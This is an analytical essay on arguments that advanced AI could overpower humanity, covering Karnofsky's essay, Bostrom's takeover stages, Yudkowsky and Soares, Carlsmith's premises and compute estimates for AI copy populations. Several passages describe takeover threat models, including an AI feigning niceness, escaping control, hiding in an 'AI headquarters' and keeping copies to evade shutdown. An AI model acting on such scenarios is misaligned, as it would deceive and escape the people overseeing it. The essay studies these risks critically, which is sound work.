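# Arguments that AI could defeat humanity regardless of its motives

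## What the argument says and why it sets motive aside

Some arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence are meant to show that advanced AI systems could overpower all humans combined, leaving for later the question of whether they would try. The best-known version is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay Holden Karnofsky published in June 2022 on his blog, Cold Takes. Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded much of the early research on AI risk.

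Karnofsky argues that if AI systems of the kind he had been writing about set out to defeat humanity, for whatever reason, they could succeed even against the combined forces of the entire world. He uses "defeat" to mean that "we could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained," not that AI might subtly manipulate people or leave them less informed.

He asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep designing AI systems that have human-like research and planning abilities and that coordinate with each other to try to overthrow humanity. He doesn't explain how this would come about, and he admits that what follows will feel "wacky" to anyone who has trouble imagining it. He leaves the question of why AI might attack to later essays. For now, he wants readers to agree only that "we'd be in trouble if this happened".

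### Karnofsky's reasons for the order

Karnofsky found that many people accept that AI could be dangerous but assume the danger lies in humans misusing it. They find the idea of AI itself going to war with humans "comical and wild". An essay that opened with a theory of machine motives would probably lose these readers early. So he admits at the start that his premise is weird, asks readers to grant it, and tries to make the rest concrete. This is a sensible way to present an unfamiliar idea, but it doesn't support the premise.

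Karnofsky also thinks that people who reject the claim about AI's strength cannot usefully discuss AI with people who accept it. The AI he worries about is powerful enough that it might defeat civilization. One person may use "AI" to mean a chatbot with an off switch, while another means several hundred million tireless remote workers. Talk of what AI might "want" will then sound absurd to the first person. Karnofsky expects this miscommunication in "pretty much any conversation about AI". He has a point about conversations on catastrophe, but the claim is too broad, because two people can argue productively about biased hiring software or lost jobs without settling whether AI could conquer the world.

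The claim that AI could defeat humanity is also why Karnofsky treats AI as a priority at all. He spent years looking for well-evidenced ways to help people in poor countries, and he still regards that as among the best things a person can work on. He considers unemployment, misinformation and other social harms from AI to be real concerns, but says that if they were the biggest ones he would probably still be working on global poverty. He notes that forecasting is hard, and that civilization has come through world wars and huge changes in technology without seeming to come close to collapse. He therefore thinks only a threat on the scale of total defeat justifies so much effort on a speculative technology.

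All of these are reasons for discussing strength before motive. None of them is a reason to think that motive matters less.

### The argument in steps

Stripped down, the argument runs like this:

1. People will build AI of a certain kind.
2. If that AI tried to defeat humanity, it would probably succeed.
3. So something follows about how much danger humanity is in.

Step 2 is the ability claim. An ability-first argument establishes this claim while setting motive aside, then draws a conclusion about danger.

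The "certain kind" of AI in step 1 can be either human-level AI or superintelligence. Human-level AI, as Karnofsky describes it, can do more or less any intellectual task that a person could do working remotely from a computer. It has no body, but it can write software, trade shares, plan a research project and hire people to do the physical parts. Superintelligence, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized with his 2014 book of that title, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets a lower bar, applying the term to any system that surpasses human-level cognition. Karnofsky thinks superintelligence would be enough to defeat humanity, and that human-level AI would be too if there were enough copies of it.

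Step 1 is a forecast based on earlier writing. Karnofsky says in a footnote that his conclusion depends on the view that AI able to do most of what humans do to advance science and technology could arrive this century. Elsewhere he calls such a system PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", and judges it more likely than not this century, with a better than 10% chance within about 15 years. People who build AI now talk about much shorter periods. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that "powerful AI" might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. He means AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running in millions of copies.

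Writers differ in how strongly they state step 2. Karnofsky mostly writes that an attack "could succeed", which is weaker than saying that it probably would. Amodei gives his imagined population of AI systems "a fairly good shot". The stronger wording in step 2 is more useful to examine, because the claim that an attack could succeed is hard to dispute but supports few conclusions.

Bostrom calls an extreme form of the ability in step 2 a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other advantages large enough to achieve complete world domination. An AI with this advantage would easily satisfy the ability claim, but the claim does not require any single system to have it. Karnofsky has in mind a large population of AIs acting together, none of which needs to be far ahead of people or of the other AIs.

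That leaves step 3, where most of the trouble is. "Something follows" is vague on purpose, because people who accept the first two steps go on to draw at least three different conclusions:

- Defeat is possible.
- Alarm is justified.
- Defeat is likely.

Each of the three conclusions needs a different addition to the argument. To conclude that defeat is possible, a person need only add that an AI might attempt it. To conclude that alarm is justified, they need a principle about how to treat something that could destroy everyone if it tried. Karnofsky draws this second conclusion. He thinks anyone who accepts the ability claim, along with his forecast, should already worry about misaligned AI before analysing how an AI might form its own goals, and he would put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks such a system is safe. To conclude that defeat is likely, a person needs an estimate of how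 probable an attempt is, which steps 1 and 2 do not provide. The following sections test each conclusion separately.

In the title of Karnofsky's essay, "could" describes a capability, though a quick reader may take it as a forecast. In the same sense, a locksmith could open almost any front door in town, but his skill is very little evidence that he will open a neighbour's door tonight.

Amodei accepts that AI could defeat humanity and that alarm is justified, but he doesn't conclude that AI will do so. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with a population of 50 million, and thinks it would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world, by military force or through influence, "if for some reason it chose to do so". He thinks a competent security official might call this the most serious national security threat in a century. For him, the key question is the "if it chose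 to" part, and he denies that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles. He thinks the overall odds of overcoming the risks are good if people act decisively and carefully.

Press coverage partly lost this distinction. *Country of geniuses in a data center* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in *Fortune*, paraphrased Amodei as describing brainpower that would "put the world at risk merely by existing", though the article's next paragraph quotes his sentence with the "if" included. Amodei does call the situation dangerous, so the paraphrase has some basis, but it attributes the risk to strength alone, while he says it depends partly on what the AI systems would choose to do.

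*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a stricter rule. It rejects any direct inference from advanced intelligence to human extinction. Instead, it describes a chain that runs from a hazardous process, through effects in the world and failed attempts to intervene, to a failure to recover. The paper holds that every link needs its own empirical or theoretical argument, and that evidence for one link does not automatically support the whole chain. By that rule, even a perfect proof that AI could defeat humanity would leave most of the case that it is likely to do so still to be made.

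### Where motive enters in fuller arguments

Karnofsky addresses motive in a later essay, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* He argues that disaster is likely by default if today's methods of training AI lead directly to powerful enough systems, assuming developers race ahead without specific countermeasures. The danger he describes requires AI that is both powerful enough to defeat humans and aiming for states of the world that humans did not intend.

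The second ingredient is misalignment, which means that an AI's goals differ from those its makers or users intended. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, also counts goals that conflict with the intentions of society more broadly. A misaligned system does not need to hate anyone under either definition. Karnofsky uses the word "aim" to avoid implying emotion. The chess computer Deep Blue aimed for checkmate in the sense that it calculated the results of possible moves and picked those that fitted a plan for reaching it. Similarly, a shopping assistant told to find a great television at a great price might actually be aiming for a high satisfaction score. The two aims produce the same behaviour until deceiving the customer becomes the easier way to get the score.

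An AI with a wrong aim would not necessarily try to take over the world. The usual reason for thinking it might is instrumental convergence, the thesis that power and resources are useful for most goals, so agents with very different goals may seek them. A person who wants to cure malaria and a person who wants to win an election will both do better with more money. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report written at Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith states this as the hypothesis that, by default, suitably strategic and intelligent agents, planning in suitable ways, will have incentives to gain and keep power because it helps them pursue their objectives. He contrasts a power-seeking AI, which would work against the people trying to stop it, with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

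Carlsmith's report is a good place to see how much an ability-first argument leaves out, because he numbers his premises. Each assumes that the ones before it are true, and the deadline for all of them is 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (science, strategy, engineering, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over humans would achieve.
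2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build versions that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build versions that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects, on the order of more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
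6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Disempowerment means that humans lose control over their collective future, whether or not they survive. Premises 1 and 5 are mainly about AI's abilities, premise 2 is about human incentives, and premise 6 is about what is valuable. Premises 3 and 4 are about AI systems' motives, and Carlsmith ties both premises to "problems with their objectives". An ability-first argument uses roughly premises 1 and 5 and skips 3 and 4. In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of a catastrophe by this route at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Because he gives premises 3 and 4 their own probabilities, a reader who doubts them can accept everything he says about AI's abilities and still arrive at a far lower figure.

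Even Carlsmith's list does not fully separate capability from motive. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides his first premise into capabilities, goal-directedness and situational awareness, and a system that consistently pursues goals over long periods has something like a motive.

The case can also be stated as four premises: humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it; if humanity can build such AI, it will; some of that AI will be misaligned; and misaligned AI with that much power will try to disempower humanity, because doing so serves almost any goal. If "capable" means that the AI would succeed if it tried, the conclusion that AI will disempower humanity follows almost by definition. In this version, the claim about ability is part of the word "capable" in the first premise, and the last two premises concern motive. Without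 those two, it follows only that humanity will build AI that could disempower it, not that the AI will do so.

Other writers put the parts in the opposite order from Karnofsky. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by the researcher Katja Grace, outlines the standard case with bad goals first, followed by the claim that AI systems with such goals could take control of the future. The order makes no logical difference when all the premises must be true, but it affects what a writer has to establish at each step. By Carlsmith's fifth premise, the attempt is already under way, so he can ask whether humans would correct that failure in time, given the warnings they had received and the other AI systems around. Karnofsky considers the conflict first, so he has to stipulate who is attacking and how well they cooperate.

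## Two routes to the ability: greater intelligence and greater numbers

Writers defend the claim that AI could defeat humanity in two main ways. The older argument is that a superintelligent AI, far cleverer than any person, would out-plan and out-invent humanity. Karnofsky prefers a second argument, that a vast number of AI copies working at once could defeat humanity even if none were cleverer than a good human professional. This advantage can be called supernumerosity. The two arguments rest on different evidence and face different objections, so a reader can reject one and accept the other.

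### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, lists them with their uses:

- Intelligence amplification, for making itself smarter.
- Strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition.
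- Social manipulation, for winning support and getting free of human control.
- Hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure.
- Technology research, for creating military force and surveillance.
- Economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for everything else.

An AI has a superpower in this sense only if its skill substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. For hacking, the AI would have to outdo all the world's hackers and security engineers put together, not just the best hacker alive.

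It would not need all six at the start, because one skill can produce others. A system that excelled only at AI research could build itself the social skills it lacked. Bostrom's takeover scenario has four stages:

1. Researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes more and more useful in improving itself.
2. The AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and an intelligence explosion follows, in which each gain speeds up the next. Along the way it may develop the superpowers it didn't already have.
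3. It prepares in secret. It forms a long-term plan, pretends to be nice, and escapes human control if it needs to.
4. It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

In his Cold Takes summary of Bostrom, Karnofsky adds that an AI that plans better than humans can imagine would also avoid any takeover attempt that they might detect and stop. If so, people should not count on a clumsy first attempt as a warning.

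Much of the argument's force comes from the definition of a superpower. Few people would doubt that an AI could win if it could out-plan, out-invent and out-earn the rest of the world combined. It is doubtful that such an AI will ever exist, though Bostrom thinks one will because of the intelligence explosion in stage 2. If AI instead improves steadily and many developers have systems of similar strength, no single system is likely to hold a superpower in Bostrom's sense, because its rivals are part of the civilization it has to exceed.

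Bostrom also argues that a patient agent with quite modest abilities, including human-level intelligence, could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. But he assumes the agent has no opponents, so his argument doesn't apply to a fight.

Bostrom's main evidence that intelligence brings power is that humans, who have a slightly wider set of mental functions than other animals, dominate the planet. *Superintelligence 8* reproduces part of a review of his book in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes this inference. Davis points out that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to a person as a person does to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse, since mice get along fine even though elephants have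 far bigger brains.

Some members of the reading group attributed human power to culture, meaning the ability to store knowledge and pass it on. One wrote that humans 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to modern people with the internet. Another replied that Stone Age people had already spread over the whole planet, which chimpanzees never did. If culture is the source of human power, a single brilliant machine is less frightening than Bostrom supposes, and a million ordinary machines that can copy what they learn to one another would be more frightening.

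The group also argued about how much an AI could achieve with only one superpower. One member worried that an AI could make trillions of dollars by trading shares. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets rather than tolerate this, and would make buyers sign on paper in person. Money, persuasion and hacking work through institutions that people run and can suspend, though doing so would cause some harm. Weapons research depends less on these institutions, which may be why defenders of the first route rely heavily on new technology.

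### "We'd Lose"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the same route in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's website, Chapter 6, "We'd Lose", addresses how AI could beat humanity in a fight, how it could threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer, whether the imagined technology breaks the laws of physics, and whether a decisive technological lead would take long to build.

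AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes how an AI with internet access could gain power in the physical world. It could first pay, persuade or blackmail people into acting for it. Hacking the systems that control infrastructure would give it leverage, and controlling robots and heavy machinery would eventually give it a physical presence. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a real case as evidence for the first step. A language model with an X account, under the name Truth_Terminal, asked its audience for money to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. The case shows that people will give money to an AI that asks for it, but this is far from showing that an AI could win a contest with governments that have police forces and armies.

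Yudkowsky and Soares compare a fight between humanity and AI to a game against Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human player. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even without knowing which moves it will make. Similarly, they don't try to predict how the fight would go. They call the details of the future "hard calls" and the overall outcome an "easy call".

The analogy is good evidence that a person can be confident of a result without knowing the steps, but weaker evidence that an AI would defeat humanity. Chess players start with equal forces and see the whole board, whereas a new AI would start with no land or factories, and its opponents would control its electricity. Even a perfect chess player loses from a bad enough starting position. The two sides disagree about how bad the AI's position would be, and the chess analogy doesn't resolve that. A reviewer in Lawfare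 lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not conclusively settle: how hard alignment is, what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists, and whether a misaligned AI's revolt would succeed.

### Experiments, factories and physical limits

The main objection to the intelligence route is that getting things done takes more than thinking. Experiments take time, building factories takes longer, and intelligence can't change the laws of physics.

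Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. On the book's website, in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster. A civilization of minds that think a thousand times faster than people would likewise have to wait for the results of its experiments.

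They then argue that the wait would be short, because thought can partly replace experiment. A better reasoner gets more out of data it already has. Their example is general relativity, which astronomers did not test on new observations until the solar eclipse of 1919. The theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's did not, and careful thinkers could tell that it was right. A better reasoner can also find quicker tests, run many rough ones side by side, or build a device that works whichever theory turns out to be right. The builders of GPS did this last thing by putting in two clocks, one that used relativity and one that didn't.

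General relativity is a favourable case, since the old data were precise and the theory was simple. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, where researchers kept finding and removing the slowest step. The project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, saving about 13% of the time and 10% of the money. That is a good record for a large project, but weak evidence that intelligence removes bottlenecks. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the need for experiments will constrain AI much less than people intuitively expect, but they don't estimate how much less.

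*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, also on the book's website, gives a different answer about the limits of physics. Nature already contains machines that would sound absurd if someone proposed them. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and they can double their numbers in less than a day. Living things are also far from the physical limits, because evolution can build only by small steps that each bring an immediate benefit. The nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck and back up again, a route that made sense in fish. An engineer could improve on such designs, and a much smarter engineer could improve on them further.

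This shows that such machines are possible, but not how soon an AI could build them. One of Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples shows how far engineering can lag behind what physics allows. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books in the world would fit, in principle, into a speck of material one two-hundredth of an inch wide. More than six decades later, after enormous investment, a memory card's storage element is several times wider than that speck and holds about a fifty-seventh of the information. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an AI thinking at least 10,000 times faster than people would need far less time, which returns the dispute to how much the need for experiments would slow it down.

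The blog Astral Codex Ten (2025) describes a bolder reply. A chimpanzee in a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never foresee ladders, arrows or helicopters, and people who call some feat impossible may be in the same position. That may be so, but the analogy applies equally well to feats that physics does forbid, so it can't help anyone tell which feats are possible. It is a reason for modesty about what AI cannot do, but it doesn't show how likely it is that AI can do any particular thing.

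Economists have a way to put numbers on a related bottleneck, the one inside AI research itself. That research needs both ideas and computing power for experiments, and a shortage of either holds back the other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a standard formula for such cases. If *C* is computing power and *L* is research labour, each set to 1 today and given equal weight, then

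pace of progress = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. When ρ is negative, neither can fully do so. Now let *L* grow without limit while *C* stays at 1. The second term shrinks to nothing, and the pace levels off at (½)^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.2, that is 2 to the fifth power, or 32, close to the article's figure of about 30. So even an unlimited supply of godlike AI researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold.

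Even a thirtyfold speed-up would fit thirty years of progress into one, which is still worrying. The ceiling also depends heavily on ρ. It is 4 when ρ is −0.5 and 1,024 when ρ is −0.1. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research, so the formula clarifies what the two sides disagree about but can't yet be used to settle who is right.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that data would also be in short supply. Automated researchers in a sealed data centre could not learn most real-world tasks, because the relevant data don't exist yet. Those data are created only when AI works in a real economy, for customers whose preferences nobody can simulate. If this is correct, a sudden takeover by a system that has barely left the laboratory is much less plausible, because AI would first have to spread through the economy. People would then have more time to notice trouble,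 but they would also come to depend on the systems they were watching.

### The checkpoints argument

Some critics build a whole case on that extra time. The seven scholars behind *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstruct it as the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument". Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, events would have to pass several points at which people could stop them. The reconstruction lists five:

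- building the superintelligence at all
- giving up control of the resources it runs on
- developing a fully automated economy
- granting it access to weapons of mass destruction
- failing to shut it down once it becomes a threat

The list draws on several critics. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one." Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would try to preserve people because it would know it needed them to supply its energy and chips. Only a fully automated economy would end that dependence, and they expect many milestones before then. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether, if an AI tried to exterminate people, they wouldn't notice and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he was referring to malicious use.

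These critics reject different claims. Pinker does not dispute the ability claim, but he rejects the forecast that people will build such a system. Richards and colleagues do dispute the ability, at least until the economy can run without human workers. But an AI that needs human labour has a reason to keep people alive and no obvious reason to leave them in charge, and Karnofsky counts enslavement as "defeat".

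The seven scholars have little hope for the four later checkpoints. A superintelligence by definition far exceeds people at planning and persuasion, so they expect it to earn or steal resources without permission. They also expect it to foresee a shutdown, keep copies of itself in many places, and become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage. They have more hope for the first checkpoint, the decision whether to build, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to make it. New abilities have surprised developers before. No laboratory joined when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, called in 2023 for a six-month pause on the most advanced AI work.

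The scholars are persuasive about the first checkpoint because they have evidence, including a real request for restraint that failed. Their case against the other four rests mostly on the definition of superintelligence. A superintelligent planner would by definition find the best available way to get power and chips, but that way might not be good enough. Their reply also covers only AI far beyond human ability. Karnofsky needs another argument for systems at roughly human level, which would have a harder time getting past the later checkpoints.

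### Human-level AI in vast numbers

Karnofsky supposes that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036. Training such a system costs far more than running it afterwards. He compares this to Windows, which was expensive for Microsoft to develop but which customers can run cheaply on a home computer. Whoever could afford to train the AI could therefore run an enormous number of copies.

Karnofsky takes his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses the human brain as a guide to how much computing human-level AI might need. He assumes 10³⁰ FLOP to train the system and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run one copy, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the computing used to train one AI could run about 317 million copies for a year each.

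By his comparisons, that is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion. These comparisons are conservative because each copy runs day and night, while a full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,766 hours in a year. Measured in working hours, 317 million copies would equal about 1.4 billion employees.

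The estimate is a single division, so changing an input changes the answer in proportion. The table includes the largest training run in the mid-2026 data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used for AI. That run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

| Computing used in training | Copies for a year at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | Copies for a year at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP (Karnofsky) | 317 million | 32 million |
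| 10²⁷ FLOP | 317,000 | 32,000 |
| 5×10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 158,000 | 16,000 |

Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ for the computing power needed to run one copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Changing only that figure to her 10¹⁵ would cut the population to 32 million. But he points out that using all her central assumptions would give a larger population than his, because they also imply that training takes much more computing power. The more computing power training takes, the more the AI's creator must have, and the more copies that computing power can run.

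Conversely, if human-level AI takes little compute to train and arrives early, its first population will be small. A system trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, only twice the Grok 4 figure, would start with about 317,000 copies, using Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run each one. That many clever workers, about the population of a medium-sized city, might matter a great deal in AI research, but they would not be comparable to the human race.

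### Could the developer afford the copies?

When the essay appeared on a discussion forum, some readers doubted that there would be enough money to run hundreds of millions of copies. One asked what would happen if a developer spent 99% of its budget on training. The remaining 1% would be enough to run only a few million copies.

The number of copies a developer could run depends partly on whether it owns its computers. An owner still has them when training ends. If the training run lasted 100 days, the same machines could run about 1.2 billion copies for the next 100 days, at the same efficiency. A developer that rented its computers would have to pay again. A defender of the estimate granted this in the thread, but thought it likely that investors who had risked a large sum on a speculative project would put up at least as much again once it had worked. The defender also thought it likely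 that someone would soon be able to afford twice the training cost, since computing keeps getting cheaper.

Recent figures favour the defender. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that final training runs take up a minority of what companies spend on computing for research and development. In October 2025, Epoch AI separately estimated that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to run models rather than to develop them. If both figures apply to the same company, its final training run uses less than about 28% of its total computing power, so the 99% case is far from what leading developers do. Epoch AI's figures also show that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so a company with a breakthrough could try to rent a great deal more.

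Another reader raised a problem that money may not solve. Today's models take little compute to run because they mostly stop learning when training ends. An AI that had to keep learning on the job might repeatedly need a large share of the compute used to train it, and the number of AIs that could run would shrink accordingly.

### Checking the estimate against 2026

Karnofsky's assumption about training no longer looks extravagant. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Reaching 10³⁰ FLOP would take 2,000 times the computing used to train Grok 4. At the same growth rate, that would happen in a little under five years, well before 2036. This assumes that someone will pay for the growth to continue.

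The running cost is harder to check, because nobody knows how much machine thought equals an hour of human work. Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many human workers would match the output of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and GPT-5 was producing roughly 19 trillion a day. The first method puts human thought at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day, which makes GPT-5's output equal to that of 80 million workers. The second uses software tasks that take a person an hour. GPT-5 needs between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for each, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining the two, Epoch AI settled on about 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. It stressed that the figure covers only the tasks AI could already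 do.

These numbers also allow a rough test of Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses between 100 billion and 600 billion FLOP per token. At 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human work, one digital worker needs between 3×10¹² and 1.7×10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Karnofsky's figure falls near the upper end of that range. With that range, his formula gives between 95,000 and 5.7 million AI-years for a training run the size of Grok 4's. His method therefore holds up reasonably well on current models, but his headline number depends on training runs that nobody is known to have carried out yet.

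*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) bases a newer estimate on chip supply instead of a training run. It starts with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits production of AI chips. From the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027, it estimates how many chips could be equipped and how many agents, meaning copies of a model each working through a task by itself, those chips could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 million to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable current models. For cheap models, *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) puts the upper bound at nearly 2 billion.

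Populations of roughly the size Karnofsky imagined may therefore be possible years before 2036. But Li and Bye count all the AI chips in the world, while Karnofsky's copies belong to one developer. Their agents also do particular jobs, while his can do anything a remote worker can. And data centres take time to build, so some of the chips will come into use late.

Karnofsky calls 317 million AI copies a starting point and doesn't claim that they could beat 8 billion people. In his scenario, the copies would earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, until there were billions of them with an economy as large as the human one. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. At the faster rate, 317 million copies would outnumber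 the world's working-age population in under two years. But people are paying for that growth now, and they would presumably stop if they thought it was helping an enemy.

Output may also grow more slowly than headcount, as it does when programmers are added to a software project. In a July 2026 report, Epoch AI argued that millions of automated researchers could face limits in dividing, coordinating and recombining their work. The comparison with an army also assumes that the copies would act together, which depends on their motives as much as their abilities.

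The two routes are closely related. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a fictional AI no smarter than a "moderately genius human" still wins because it is fast and can be copied. On the book's website, in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, they guess that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running in August 2025. They expect the first AI that could take over with a million instances to have that many very soon after it appears. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* combines both advantages. It projects that a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed, which equals the total thinking speed of 50 million people.

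### Bodies and plugs

The copies exist only on computers, but Karnofsky argues that an AI without a body could still be dangerous. It could make money, recruit human allies, and operate robots and military equipment remotely. He asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. Most people would worry about them, and he thinks they should worry about AIs for the same reason. The comparison counters the idea that bodies are essential, but it leaves out the large difference that computers can be switched off and another planet's population can't.

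Karnofsky agrees that people's ability to shut down servers would make things harder for hostile AIs. If the AIs acted openly, he writes on Cold Takes, people could attack or disconnect the few areas where most servers are. The AIs would therefore need a safe place, which he calls an "AI headquarters". It might legally belong to human allies recruited through deception, threats or sincere promises, or it might be an ordinary company's data centre where the AIs appeared to be doing their jobs. It could then grow until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. He offers this scenario as an illustration and admits that it is speculative.

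A large population would be hard to house in secret. Epoch AI estimates that one of the biggest AI data centres, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and draws about 1.1 gigawatts. If its chips did useful work at the rate Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's, the site could run about 1.7 million of Karnofsky's copies. All 317 million would need nearly 190 such sites. Even on the lowest estimate of what each copy needs to run, based on the GPT-5 figures, they would need about five, each drawing as much electricity as a city. Better chips will lower these numbers. For now, though, most of a population that size would have to run in data centres whose locations are known, and it would have to hide what it was doing there. That makes the unplugging objection stronger against human-level AI than Karnofsky allows, provided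 that somebody is watching what the machines do.

He doubts that limiting the number of AIs would help. If people kept human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers, the rest would be what his colleague Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." An escaped AI could copy itself onto those spare machines with little competition for space. But this danger depends on weak computer security, which people can improve before the AI arrives.

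Someone also has to decide to shut AI down. *Can't we just unplug it?* points out that a system can gain influence too fast for anyone to react, and that people who have come to depend on it may not want it off. It also asks who "we" are, and how "we" would agree. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he notes that revolts often turn into open fighting quickly once the rebels see a chance to win. One reader objected that a civil war divides people, while an AI takeover would threaten almost everyone and so give them a reason to unite. But the reader conceded that humanity has a poor record of uniting against global problems.

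Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes companies' experiments with layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop individual agents and cut off the resources they use. Powerful systems run across many computers at once, so unplugging one machine would not stop them. Researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

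## What counts as defeat, and the study that tested ability alone

How strong an AI would have to be to defeat humanity depends on what counts as defeat. Karnofsky counts killing people, enslaving them and forcibly containing them, but these make very different demands on an attacker. Containing people requires guards and fences, whereas killing everyone requires reaching every remote island, submarine and Antarctic research station. Evidence that AI could take control of the world is therefore not enough to show that it could kill everyone.

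### Loss of control, disempowerment and extinction

The least demanding outcome is loss of control. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), uses the term for cases where AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes cases where people passively give up control, as well as cases where AI systems actively undermine it, so loss of control doesn't require a fight. According to the Consensus, current systems are not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control, though there is growing evidence that they have some of the abilities they would need.

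Losing control of AI is also different from losing control of human affairs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Airline passengers are in roughly this position, since they choose their destination even though few of them could fly the plane.

Disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki define it, is permanent, and humanity has no realistic way of getting its influence back. Handing decisions to AI does not count as long as people can take them back. This makes disempowerment harder to bring about, in one respect, than Karnofsky's "defeat". An AI that ruled the world for twenty years and then lost to a revolt would have defeated humanity without permanently disempowering it. Anyone who argues that AI could disempower humanity has to show that AI could keep power as well as seize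 it.

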